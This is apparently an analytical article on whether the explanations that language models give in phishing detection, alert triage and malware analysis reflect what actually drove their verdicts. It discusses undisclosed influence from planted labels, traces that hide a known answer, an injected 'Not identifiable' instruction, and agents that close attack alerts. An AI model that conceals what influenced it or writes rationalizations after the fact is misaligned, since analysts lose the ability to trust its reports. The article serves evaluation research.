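A proposed test would measure both. The researchers would give a model the same page several times with a neutral line, such as "scan pending", and several times with a line stating that six scanners had flagged the address. They would also try favourable labels on phishing pages. An influence would count as undisclosed if two conditions held:

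- The label changed the verdict more often than repeated runs with the neutral line did.
- The stated reasons did not present the label as a reason for the verdict. Mentioning the label and then dismissing it would not be enough.

Suppose a model given the neutral line flags 5 of 100 harmless pages. Given the scanners' label, it flags the same 5 and 40 others. If 10 of the 40 new explanations give the label as a reason, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent and there are 30 apparent cases of undisclosed influence. If two neutral runs typically disagree on 2 pages, a couple of the 40 changes may be due to chance. The researchers should score the reasoning trace and the text shown to users separately, because the label may appear as a reason in only one of them.

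The test should include correct labels as well as false ones. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Most scanner labels are presumably helpful, so a test with only false labels could overstate how often a model acknowledges them in everyday use. To detect the influence of a correct label, the researchers would need pages that the model often gets wrong without the label.

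Unlike a stolen answer key, a reputation score is legitimate evidence, and a model may be right to use it, but the reader needs to know that it did. On the fake Brindlepay page, for example, a good score would describe the florist's site as a whole and might not cover a page that an attacker added yesterday.

Undisclosed influence can also lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a page is phishing at 1 to 10, and a scanner's alarm multiplies those odds by ten, making them even. A language model then also labels the page as phishing. If the model only copied the scanner's label, the odds should stay even. An analyst who mistakes the model's verdict for an independent alarm of the same strength will multiply the odds by ten again and conclude that the page has a 91 per cent chance of being phishing.

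## Editing the logo, title or colours that the model cited

A planted label shows whether a model leaves out something that influenced it. To test whether the cues it does mention influenced its answer, researchers can edit those cues. If the model attributes its answer to a logo, they change the logo, leave the rest of the input unchanged and ask again.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar turned this idea into an automatic procedure in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (October 2025). Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues published an expanded version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, in September 2026. Vision-language models (VLMs) accept pictures as well as text. The researchers used ordinary photographs, but the procedure could also work on screenshots of phishing pages.

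### How the test works

The expanded version has six steps:

1. The model answers a question about a picture and then, in the same conversation, explains its answer.
2. A second language model lists the visual features that the explanation gives as support and keeps the two most important.
3. The second model writes an instruction for changing one of these features, and an image editor carries it out. The instruction also states what must stay the same.
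4. Software checks that the edit stayed local. It marks out the object that was supposed to change and compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. An edit passes if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the marked area changed and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside it did. A failed edit gets one retry, and the researchers discard it if it fails again.
5. The model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer.
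6. The second model scores the new answer and the new explanation.

The answer score $A_i$ is 1 if the new answer fits the picture after edit $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation score $E_i$ is 1 if the new explanation relies only on things that are still in the picture, and 0 if it still cites a feature that the edit removed or altered. The consistency score for one edit is the product of the two, and the overall score is the average over all $k$ edits:

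$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \cdot E_i$$

The two results for each edit are multiplied, so a model gets credit for an edit only if it passes both checks. If it passes both after the first edit but only the answer check after the second, its overall score is 1/2.

In one test, a model identified the sport in a picture as rugby, citing the oval ball. The editor replaced the ball with a round football, but the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval, so it scored 0. In another test, a model dated a street scene to the 1950s, citing the cars. When the editor put in cars from the 1990s, the model answered "1990s" and cited one of the new cars, so it scored 1.

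The 2025 version of the method requires the output to change in a predictable way when the editor alters a feature that the explanation cited as decisive. The 2026 version drops this requirement because several features can support the same answer. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, "car" is still the right answer after the editor removes the headlights. The model passes as long as its new explanation doesn't cite the missing headlights.

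The 2026 version also makes its edits cumulatively. The editor applies the second change to the already edited picture, so the final picture lacks both original features.

### Scores for six models

Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 picture-question pairs. Of these, 160 showed everyday scenes, 80 showed the view from the front of a car, and 60 tested spatial reasoning, such as which way an object was facing. The consistency scores in the table cover up to two edits for each explanation.

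| Model | Answer score, one edit | Explanation score, one edit | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Newer and stronger models than these exist, and they may do better.

Every model was better at adjusting its answer than its explanation. In at least 16 per cent of Gemma's tests with one edit, the new answer was acceptable but the explanation wasn't. A phishing detector with this fault could give the right verdict but cite a logo that is no longer on the page.

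Scores also depended on the subject. Gemini scored 0.65 on driving scenes and 0.61 on everyday ones, but only 0.43 on spatial reasoning, where Gemma fell to 0.22. A login page has little in common with any of these pictures, so the results are a poor guide to how well the models would do on phishing.

Gemini's score also depends on which second language model lists the features and scores the results. It was 0.60 with Qwen3-235B and 0.54 with GPT-5.2. In the 2025 study, which used 120 everyday pictures, a similar substitution lowered Gemini's score from 0.67 to 0.56. GPT-5.2 may score more strictly, or it may have picked features that led to harder edits. Using a different image editor changed the 2026 scores by only about 0.01.

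Gemini and GLM differ by 0.03, half the effect of changing the judge, so their order means little. When the judge rated each response from 1 to 5 instead of passing or failing it, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.16 to 0.08.

The general finding that all six models often fail is better supported. Five complete runs with Gemini averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Two people also scored 100 of the edits by hand. They agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those.

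### What a failure or a pass can show

Ding and colleagues treat a failure on their test as evidence of a faithfulness gap, but they take a pass to show only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency. They don't claim to recover the model's internal reasoning.

A failure can have more than one cause. The model that kept describing an oval ball may have recognised rugby from something else in the picture and mentioned the ball because people associate it with the sport, in which case its original explanation was unfaithful. Or it may have relied on the ball the first time and then misperceived the edited picture.

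Misperception is probably common. In a side experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B counted the axles on vehicles in 48 driving pictures. It was right 69 per cent of the time on the originals and 34.5 per cent on the edited versions. Showing the model the edited picture of the ball and asking only what shape the ball is would help test whether misperception is the cause. If the model answers "round" but still explains "rugby" by citing an oval ball, misperception is not the cause.

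Passes are harder to interpret when an explanation cites several features. Suppose a model cites three features, one of which did not influence its answer, and the editor alters that one. The answer stays the same, and the judge accepts this because the other two features still support it. The new explanation leaves out the altered feature, so the model gets a full score even though its original explanation cited an irrelevant feature.

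The judge also has little basis for deciding whether the remaining features are enough, because the printed prompts include the question, both answers, both explanations and the editing instructions, but not the pictures.

### Eight versions of the Brindlepay page

Suppose a model names the brand on the fake Brindlepay page as Brindlepay whenever the page has either the logo or the title, and otherwise answers "unknown". The colours don't affect its answer. But when asked for its reasons, it cites the logo, the title and the blue colour scheme.

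Three cues, each present or absent, give $2^3 = 8$ versions of the page. In the versions without blue, green replaces blue everywhere, including in the logo if there is one.

| Logo | Title | Blue | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Brindlepay |
| No | Yes | Yes | Brindlepay |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brindlepay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Brindlepay |
| Yes | No | No | Brindlepay |
| No | Yes | No | Brindlepay |
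| No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

If a tester starts with the full page and removes one cue at a time, the model answers "Brindlepay" every time. Removing the logo and title together changes the answer, so those two cues did matter. They are redundant, because the model can name the brand from either one. A tester who only removed cues one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of the three mattered and that the model invented its whole explanation.

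Shapley values, which average a cue's contribution over every order of adding the cues, give a better account. Three cues can come in six orders. The logo changes the answer from "unknown" to "Brindlepay" in the three orders where it comes before the title, and the title does so in the other three. The blue never changes the answer. The values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{logo}} = \tfrac{3}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{title}} = \tfrac{3}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{blue}} = 0$$

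So the model's explanation is right about the logo and the title and wrong about the blue.

Neither version of Ding and colleagues' rule would find this with single edits, because each gives the blue the same result as the logo and the title. Under the strict 2025 rule, all three cues fail, because altering any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Under the 2026 rule, all three can pass, because the other cues still justify the answer and the model only has to stop citing the one that was removed.

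Cumulative edits can do better, depending on which features the second model picks. If it picks the logo and the title, the answer changes once both are removed. Because the change comes only with the second edit, a careless tester might attribute the whole effect to the title. If it picks the logo and the blue, the title stays on the page and the answer never changes.

### Either cue or both

Shapley values have a limitation too, because they can be the same for models that follow different rules. A second model might name Brindlepay only when the logo and the title are both present. Whichever of the two comes later in the order completes the pair and gets the credit, so the Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

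Yet faithful explanations of the two models' verdicts would differ, because either the logo or the title would have been enough for the first model, while the second needed both. This also matters for security, because an attacker can hide the brand from the second model by changing only the title, but the first would still recognise the logo.

One more calculation separates them. Let $f(S)$ be 1 if the model names Brindlepay when the page has the cues in $S$, and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction between the logo $L$ and the title $T$ is

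$$I = f(\{L, T\}) - f(\{L\}) - f(\{T\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

For the first model this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and for the second it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. A negative value means the cues can stand in for each other, and a positive one means they have more effect together. A tester should therefore publish the answers for every version of the page, so that readers can calculate both measures.

Phishing pages are especially likely to identify the brand in several places, because the attacker wants the victim to recognise it. The name or emblem may appear in the logo, title, heading, footer and browser icon. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* showed that the logo alone is usually enough for a model to name the brand. Other parts of the page often identify it too, so removing one cue will often leave the model's answer unchanged, however strongly that cue would have influenced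 the model on its own.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of cues, and six cues already give 64 versions of each page. A smaller test is to remove each cue in turn from the full page, then add each cue by itself to a page that has none of them. This takes only 14 versions, including the full and the bare page. The removals show which cues the model needs to reach its verdict, and the additions show which cues are enough by themselves. For the first Brindlepay model, the additions would show that the logo and the title are each enough, but the blue is not.

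This shortcut misses some patterns. A model's answer might depend on whether at least two of the six cues are present, so that removing one cue from the full page or adding one to the bare page doesn't change it. The tester would still see that the two pages get different answers, and could then test pairs of cues.

### Published edits of phishing pages

No published experiment appears to have removed or recoloured the logo on a phishing page, kept everything else the same, and compared the result with the reasons a language-model detector gave. A few studies have done parts of this.

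In the closest study, *From ML to LLM* (2024), Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues tested the two-phase system of 2024, using Gemini 1.5 Flash both to name the brand from a screenshot and to check the address. They made 170 fake pages from 82 genuine ones by making the logos almost transparent, rotating or blurring them, or adding a watermark, grey mesh or noise.

The system caught 79.5 per cent of these pages, compared with 97.25 per cent of about 900 ordinary phishing pages. The detection rate of Phishpedia, the older logo matcher, fell from 82 to 40 per cent.

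The experiment can't show that the altered logos caused Gemini's drop of 18 percentage points. The two sets contain different pages, so we don't know how Gemini would have done on the 170 fakes with their logos intact. The researchers also gave each fake a new address that resembled the real one, which made the second step harder.

An example from Kulkarni and colleagues suggests that the addresses caused at least some of the misses. Gemini recognised Yahoo on a page with altered visual features and gave evidence for its answer. It then accepted signup-yahoo.com as a Yahoo address and did not flag the page as phishing. They don't report how many of the other misses happened this way. An older Gemini model had handled noisy logos well in the system's original tests, which also suggests that the addresses contributed to the misses.

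The experiment is still useful in practice, since a real attacker can change the logo and the address together. But the experiment can't show whether a model that cites a logo relied on that logo. The researchers didn't compare the evidence Gemini gave before and after an edit.

Li and colleagues, who built the detector *KnowPhish*, edited the text of phishing pages instead. They used 200 pages and tried three changes to the HTML: altering a character in each word, adding an instruction to answer "Not identifiable", and turning all the text into images. The last change left no useful text in the HTML, but the words were still visible on the screen. When the researchers gave GPT-4V the screenshots, the system still classified 70 per cent of the pages correctly. Deleting a brand's name from the HTML is therefore not enough to hide it from a model that also receives a screenshot.

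The most suitable set of logo edits comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024). The edits include removing the logo, changing its colour, flipping it, changing its font and replacing it with another company's, as in a YouTube login form with Raiffeisen Bank's logo. Attackers make such edits too, and the study shows manipulated logos from real phishing pages. But it tested older detectors that compare images and don't write reasons. Kulkarni and colleagues cite it as evidence that these detectors have trouble identifying the brand when the logo is altered, missing or replaced.

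### Designing a test for phishing detectors

A sound test would first keep all eight versions of the Brindlepay page at the florist's address, so that a different answer could not be due to a different domain. The address also shouldn't contain the brand's name. If it ended in "brindlepay-login", the model could still read the name there after the logo and title were removed.

The tester should record the brand the detector names separately from its verdict. Without the logo and title, a detector might no longer identify Brindlepay as the imitated brand but still label the page phishing, because a florist's website has no obvious reason to ask for an e-mail password. In that case, the detector relied on the logo and title to identify the brand but could reach the verdict without them.

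#### Making the edits

Web pages are easier to edit than photographs. The tester can change the HTML, render the page again in a browser and take a new screenshot. The screenshot then matches the code, and the rest of the page stays the same. Ding and colleagues' check for local edits would be too lenient here, because it only requires that fewer than 30 per cent of the pixels outside the edited area change. A logo usually fills a small part of a screenshot, so an image editor could also rewrite the heading and the login form and still pass.

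Each edit has to cover every place where the cue occurs, because the model could otherwise get the same information from a copy that the tester missed. A tester who removes the brand name from the title would also have to remove it from the headings, the footer and the description meant for search engines. To remove the logo, they would have to delete the picture, its file name, its written description in the HTML and the matching browser icon.

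A logo that includes the company's name needs two more versions, one with only the emblem and one with only the lettering, to test whether the model recognises the emblem or reads the name.

Blurring a logo or covering part of it is no substitute for removing it, because a model may still recognise a logo that looks badly damaged to the tester. Li and colleagues found that models often report brand names that aren't written in wordless logos. They applied nine kinds of distortion to the logos, including blur, rotation and mirroring, and the false reports persisted even when the distortions were strong.

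The logo's replacement also matters. A blank gap can make the page look broken, which might itself seem suspicious. Another bank's logo would conflict with the original brand, and the test would then measure which brand has more influence on the answer. A plain grey shape is a reasonable compromise. The tester should also make a control edit of about the same size to something the model didn't cite, such as a photograph of flowers. If that changes the answer as often as removing the logo does, the model is probably reacting to the edit itself rather than to the loss of the logo.

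#### Familiar and unfamiliar brands

A model may have learned a famous brand's colours and layout from its training data, so it could recognise the brand without reading the name. If researchers invent a company for the experiment, the model's only information about it comes from the page. The model can read the company's name in the title, but it can't have learned that the company always uses a certain blue.

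Using both kinds of brand would help to separate reading the page from recognising the brand, and would also expose one type of invented reason. If a model's explanation cites the "characteristic blue" of a company that didn't exist when the model was trained, that description can't come from training data about the brand. The model may have inferred the colour from the logo on the page, or it may produce that phrase for any page with a consistent colour scheme.

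#### Repeating the runs

A model can give different answers when shown the same page more than once, and how much they vary depends on the model and its settings. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, raising the temperature from its lowest value to 1.0 cut DeepSeek-VL2's accuracy on screenshots from 88 to 77 per cent but changed Gemini's by only 0.13 percentage points. The tester should use the detector's actual settings and run each version of the page several times.

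Twenty runs per version can detect only large effects on a single page. If the model names Brindlepay in all 20 runs with the logo, it would have to fail to name Brindlepay in at least five of the 20 runs without the logo for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Detecting smaller effects would require many pages.

#### Comparing the edits with the reasons

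The model should explain its answer in every run, so that the tester can compare the cues it cites with the cues that changed its answer. A cited cue counts as influential if changing it alters the answer in any comparison, including those where other cues are missing. By this standard, the logo and the title would count as influential for the first Brindlepay model, but the blue would not.

Suppose a detector cites the brand's colours on 90 of 100 phishing pages. On two of those 90, changing the colours changes the brand it names in at least one comparison. On the other 88, it names the same brand with or without the colours, whatever else is on the page. This is good evidence that colour was not a real reason for the detector's choice of brand on those 88 pages, even though the colours were present and a reader might have found the reason convincing.

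## A triage model trained to reason before it gives a verdict

Security software on a company's computers raises an alert, or detection, when a program does something an attacker might do. Analysts then sort the alerts, which is called triage. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) explain that an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. Analysts can face tens of thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless, so companies would like to close many automatically. But a closed alert may get no further review, and if it came from a real attack, the attack continues.

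Language models can close alerts for poor reasons. Tsegai and colleagues tested five kinds of agent on recorded company data, and each missed at least 40 per cent of the attack-related alerts. When their searches for related activity returned no records, four of the five closed at least 88 per cent of such alerts, even though a search can miss related activity.

In July 2026 the security company CrowdStrike published a triage model that writes a reasoning trace and then labels a detection on a Windows computer as malicious or benign. It is a version of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes the trace as an "auditable explanation" that analysts can review.

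The model reads a record with more than a dozen fields. Some describe what happened, such as the command that started the program and the "parent" program that issued it. Others contain earlier assessments, including a note from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, the detection rule's overall accuracy as a percentage, and a threat rate, which is the percentage of detections confirmed as real threats. As with the reputation scores in phishing prompts, the model could base its verdict on these assessments without analysing the program.

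### The price of a well-rounded prompt

To find a good prompt, CrowdStrike's researchers first had software rewrite it repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best. Their handwritten prompt got 62.0 per cent of the validation detections right, which were set aside for tuning the system. Selecting prompts for accuracy alone raised this to 87.5 per cent, but the resulting prompt relied on rigid numerical thresholds.

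The researchers then added a larger Nemotron model as a judge. It rated each prompt from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including whether the prompt drew on several fields, avoided rigid thresholds and was likely to generalise. If $q_1, \dots, q_5$ are the ratings, the prompt's score was

$$\text{accuracy} \times \min(q_1, \dots, q_5)$$

A prompt with 87.5 per cent accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.2 would score 0.175, while one with 72 per cent accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.9 would score 0.648. The researchers chose a prompt that was 72.0 per cent accurate. It instructed the model not to let any single field decide the outcome and to weigh the signals in "relative language", such as "more typical" or "higher likelihood".

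Choosing the well-rounded prompt therefore lowered validation accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. CrowdStrike defends the choice by arguing that numerical shortcuts don't generalise or explain anything useful. That may be right, since a search through so many prompts can pick up quirks of the detections used for scoring. But the published tables give a test result only for the chosen prompt, whose accuracy fell to 66.1 per cent, so we can't tell how far the threshold prompt's accuracy would have fallen.

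A rule from the threshold prompt, such as "benign if the threat rate is below 5 per cent", is crude, but an engineer can test whether the model follows it by changing one number. A trace that weighs many signals together is more pleasant to read, but its faithfulness is much harder to check.

The 87.5 per cent is also suspiciously close to the 87.7 per cent that the finished model reached on validation data. Numerical rules alone seem to capture much of what the model learned. It may have learned similar thresholds while still describing its decisions in the balanced language of the prompt. The researchers could test this by raising the threat rate from 0 to 100 in small steps, keeping the other fields fixed, and checking whether the label flips at about the same value in many records.

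### Traces written with the answer in hand

The next stage was self-training. Over 25 rounds, the model wrote traces for detections, and the researchers trained it further on the traces that led to the correct label. They concentrated on detections the model still got wrong.

Those detections often had no successful trace to learn from, so the researchers gave the original, untrained model the correct label and asked for an analysis that supported it. They told the model not to reveal that it knew the answer, including through phrases such as "we are told". A judge model then scored each trace from 1 to 5 on whether it read as genuine independent analysis, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 3.

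The judge gave a 1 to any trace that mentioned being told the answer or cited no specific values. It could give a 3 to a trace that examined several fields with specific values, but its prompt included no instruction to check those values against the record. This filter selects for plausibility and removes wording that would reveal that the model had been told the answer.

The method is defensible because a trace written to support a known label may still cite good evidence, and a model can learn from a worked solution whose author knew the answer. But the human analyst's label may rest on something outside the record, such as a conversation with the customer. The model still has to find support for that label in the fields it has, and training on the resulting trace teaches it to justify a verdict.

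Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested whether telling a model to hide a known answer makes its reasoning more independent. One of their measures compares how uncertain the model is about each next word with and without the answer. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and a trace $R$ of $|R|$ tokens, it is

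$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \big[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big]$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty (entropy) and $R_{<t}$ is the trace so far. A high value means that the answer was steering the text.

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap between its traces and the answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the researchers' scale, but the steering rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Two judge models that read only the question and the trace still rated these traces as slightly more self-contained. So a judge like CrowdStrike's could approve a trace because the model hid how much it relied on the answer.

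These differences are small, and the answers in the experiment were long replies to chatbot questions. CrowdStrike's model had to hide only one of two labels, which might steer its wording less. Peng and colleagues also reduced the steering to 33.3 by having the model write an abstract outline of the reasoning steps before filling it in.

Skipping self-training lowered the accuracy of CrowdStrike's model only slightly, from 82.6 to 81.7 per cent on test data, although the share of malicious detections it confidently recognised fell from 53.0 to 44.8 per cent. Traces written after the answer was given are therefore not the main source of the model's accuracy. They may still have shaped its explanations, but the ablations don't separate their effect from that of the traces the model wrote unaided.

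### A reward for the right label

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model wrote 16 responses to each detection and learned to favour those that received a reward. A response received 1 if it had the correct label and the required format, and 0 otherwise. A response whose reasoning invented a field or ignored the decisive one received the same reward as a response with accurate reasoning and the same label. During this stage, the average response shrank from 426 tokens to fewer than 300.

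*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a smaller triage model trained in a simulated company network, where the events belonging to each attack were known. The model lost reward for citing events that were not in its input and gained some for citing events that were part of the attack. This encourages reasons that are grounded in the input and identify the threat, but it doesn't make them faithful, because a model could base its verdict on a risk score and then cite the right events.

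The training did not make the verdicts safe either. On attack types missing from its training, Canale's model wrongly closed 36 per cent of attack alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43 and 86 per cent afterwards, depending on the run. One possible cause is that the reward favoured closing an alert whenever the model's estimated probability of an attack was below 40 per cent. CrowdStrike's reward penalises missed attacks and false alarms equally, so its threshold is 50 per cent.

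CrowdStrike leaves the caution to a second model, which estimates how likely each label is to be correct. This confidence model is another copy of Nemotron 3 Nano. It reads the detection, the trace and the label, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". If $\ell_c$ and $\ell_i$ are the log-probabilities of those two words, the estimated probability that the label is right is

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\ell_c} + e^{\ell_i}}$$

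The researchers used validation data to set confidence thresholds for three tiers. For the high tier, which would be used for automatic decisions, they targeted 98 per cent precision on benign labels and 99 per cent on malicious ones.

### Results on new detections

The full system labelled 82.6 per cent of the test detections correctly. General-purpose models with no special training did much worse: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent on a sample of 1,000. CrowdStrike gives a figure of over 98 per cent for its Charlotte AI triage agent in its product information, but that benchmark uses the decisions of one of the company's own response teams and isn't comparable.

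The more informative comparison is with a model that CrowdStrike's researchers trained to give only a label. The table gives precision and recall for each label and confidence tier.

| Test results | Label-only: precision | Label-only: recall | Reasoning: precision | Reasoning: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, high confidence | 98.3% | 21.8% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Benign, medium | 89.2% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 74.0% |
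| Benign, low | 89.2% | 75.6% | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| Malicious, high confidence | 98.3% | 34.7% | 98.9% | 53.0% |
| Malicious, medium | 98.1% | 45.7% | 92.5% | 82.2% |
| Malicious, low | 89.7% | 88.6% | 92.5% | 82.2% |

CrowdStrike writes that the reasoning system finds far more actionable detections "at the same high precision". For benign detections, this was true on the validation data, where the reasoning system's precision was 98.0 per cent and the label-only model's was 98.9 per cent. On the test data, the reasoning system's precision fell to 90.8 per cent, while the label-only model's was 98.3 per cent.

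For every 1,000 benign detections in the test data, the high tier of the reasoning system would correctly close 648 and also close about 66 malicious ones. The label-only model would close 218 benign detections and about 4 malicious ones. Both systems would miss fewer attacks in a queue that contained a smaller share of them, but the reasoning system would still be much less cautious. Because detections are closed automatically, an analyst might never read the 66 traces in which the model wrongly explained why an attack was harmless.

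The reasoning system's advantage on benign detections disappears when the two models are compared at similar precision. The label-only model's medium tier had 89.2 per cent precision and recognised 75.6 per cent of benign detections, more than the reasoning system's high tier did. The reasoning system's gain on malicious detections is better supported, because its high tier beat the label-only model's medium tier on both precision and recall.

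The table also casts doubt on CrowdStrike's claim that reasoning improves accuracy. Judging by the scores on the 1,000-detection sample, about 39 per cent of the test detections were benign. With that mix, the label-only model's low tiers alone contain correct labels for

$$0.39 \times 75.6 + 0.61 \times 88.6 \approx 83.5$$

per cent of all detections. That is at least as good as the reasoning system's 82.6 per cent.

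### Does the verdict depend on the trace?

If a model can label detections equally well without writing anything, the trace may have little to do with the label. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found this pattern when they trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They cut each trace short after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and asked for the answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point, the causal importance of the trace is

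$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS measures how far the early probability is from the final one. A score near 0 means that the model would have given much the same answer before it wrote the trace.

Training lowered this score on 19 of the 40 tasks. A model trained to answer directly did about as well on tasks where the traces ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to work out the answer from them.

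CrowdStrike's self-training might have protected its model from this. When Yu and colleagues first trained their model on 64 good traces for each of eight difficult tasks, causal importance rose to about 0.4 instead of staying near 0.05. But those traces came from a stronger model, while CrowdStrike's came from the model itself or from its untrained version, which was given the answer. The same truncation test would work on CrowdStrike's system, and the most useful place to cut the reasoning would be before its first sentence.

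The researchers report that the label becomes nearly certain once the reasoning trace has reached a conclusion, so they needed a separate confidence model.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that the probability of the final answer can be "heavily saturated" after a long reasoning trace in Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model. The study therefore measured confidence shortly before the answer.

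A near-certain label is good evidence that the label follows the trace's conclusion. If the trace ends with "this is likely benign", the model will almost always answer "benign". But the model can still read the whole record when it writes that conclusion, so it could discuss the command and the parent program at length and then base the conclusion on the threat rate.

In one of the researchers' examples of the problem, security software had reported process injection, in which an attacker runs code inside another program, involving PowerPoint. According to the trace, a standard Windows service had launched PowerPoint normally, the program was common, and the rule's accuracy and the threat rate were both 0. Its conclusion was that the detection was probably benign, and the confidence model gave that verdict a score of 0.99.

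All of these details are in the record, and together they make a convincing case. In their caption, the researchers attribute the verdict to the normal launch, but a threat rate of 0 might have been enough by itself. Either cue could replace the other, as with the logo and title on the Brindlepay page. To separate their effects, a tester would need four versions of the record, combining a normal or suspicious launch with a low or high threat rate, and would have to change any other field that repeats the same information.

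### What the confidence model gets from the trace

The best argument that the traces carry real information is that the confidence model, which reads them, becomes useful after training. Without training, its estimates clustered around 0.73, so no threshold could pick out the reliable verdicts, and high-confidence recall for benign detections was zero. Training raised that recall to 64.8 per cent.

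That comparison shows the value of training the confidence model, and the trace was present both times. In another ablation, a trained confidence model paired with the untrained triage model had a recall of 39.2 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent when the triage model was trained too. Better traces could explain the rise, but the triage model's labels had also improved, from 66.1 to 82.6 per cent correct. None of the published ablations withholds the trace.

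The confidence model may not need the reasoning. There are only two labels, so deciding whether "benign" is correct is the same task as deciding whether the detection is benign. The confidence model has the full record and was trained on thousands of examples marked correct or incorrect, so it could have become a second classifier that doesn't use the reasoning.

The drop in benign precision is also slight evidence that it doesn't check the reasoning well. On the test data it gave high confidence to many wrong "benign" labels, though each came with a trace it could have found fault with. The label-only model, which had no traces, lost much less precision.

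A direct test of whether the traces add anything would be to train one confidence model with them and another without them, then compare the two on the same verdicts. If the model with traces did better, the next step would be to find out which part of the trace helped. A hesitant phrase or an unusually long argument might indicate a mistake even when the fields named in the trace had no influence on the label. Swapping in a trace from another detection with the same label, or rewriting the trace in a uniformly confident tone, would help separate these signals from the evidence itself.

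## Computing a malware verdict from the model's stated claims

CrowdStrike's model can write a convincing trace and still base its label on something the trace leaves out. MARS, which Choi published in October 2026, prevents this by not letting the model give a verdict. The model reads evidence about a program and lists claims, for example that the program imports functions suited to injecting code into other programs. A fixed rule outside the model then turns the claims into a score and the score into a verdict. Detectors that compare a page's brand with its web address work partly the same way, with the brand as the only claim.

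### How the rule scores the claims

Ordinary analysis software collects the evidence without running the program. It extracts the functions the program imports, the readable text inside it, its digital signature and similar features. The model gives each claim one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5. If $C(x)$ is the list of claims about program $x$, the score is

$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in C(x)} w_{\text{type}(c)} \cdot m(\text{severity}(c))$$

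where $w$ is the category's weight and $m$ is 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5 for severities 1 to 5. Choi set the weights by hand. The model also writes each claim as a sentence and states its confidence, but neither affects the score.

Suppose a model makes three claims about a program. The first concerns suspicious use of an API, the set of functions an operating system offers to programs.

| Claim | Weight | Severity | Multiplier | Contribution |
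|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious API use | 2.2 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Network indicator, such as a web address | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Benign indicator, such as a trusted signature | −1.5 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | 2.25 |

The verdict is benign if the program's score is below a threshold, suspicious if it is at least the threshold, and malicious if it is at least twice the threshold. Choi chose a separate threshold for each model, using 197 programs that were not in the main test. The threshold is 2.1 for Gemma4-31B and 1.75 for Qwen3.5-397B, so three claims with a score of 2.25 give a verdict of suspicious for either model. The same claims give a verdict of benign for the other four models, whose thresholds range from 2.575 to 6.1. An explanation of the verdict therefore has to include the threshold as well as the claims.

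Anyone who knows the rule can calculate how each claim affected the verdict. If Gemma had not made the network claim, the score would have been 1.25 and the verdict "benign". GPT-4o could rarely predict what would reverse its own verdicts on industrial commands, but here the prediction requires only arithmetic. This calculation only covers deleting a claim from the list. If somebody deleted the web address from the program, the model might write a different list.

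Oddly, the formula also lowers the score more when a benign indicator has a higher severity, but a model could reasonably give a reassuring sign the lowest severity because there is nothing severe about it. In the example, the lowest severity rating would raise the total to 2.925, enough for an alert with two more of the six models.

### Concept bottleneck models

Choi relates MARS to an older design described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. For a knee X-ray, it predicts concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then grades the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that concept, and the model recalculates the grade.

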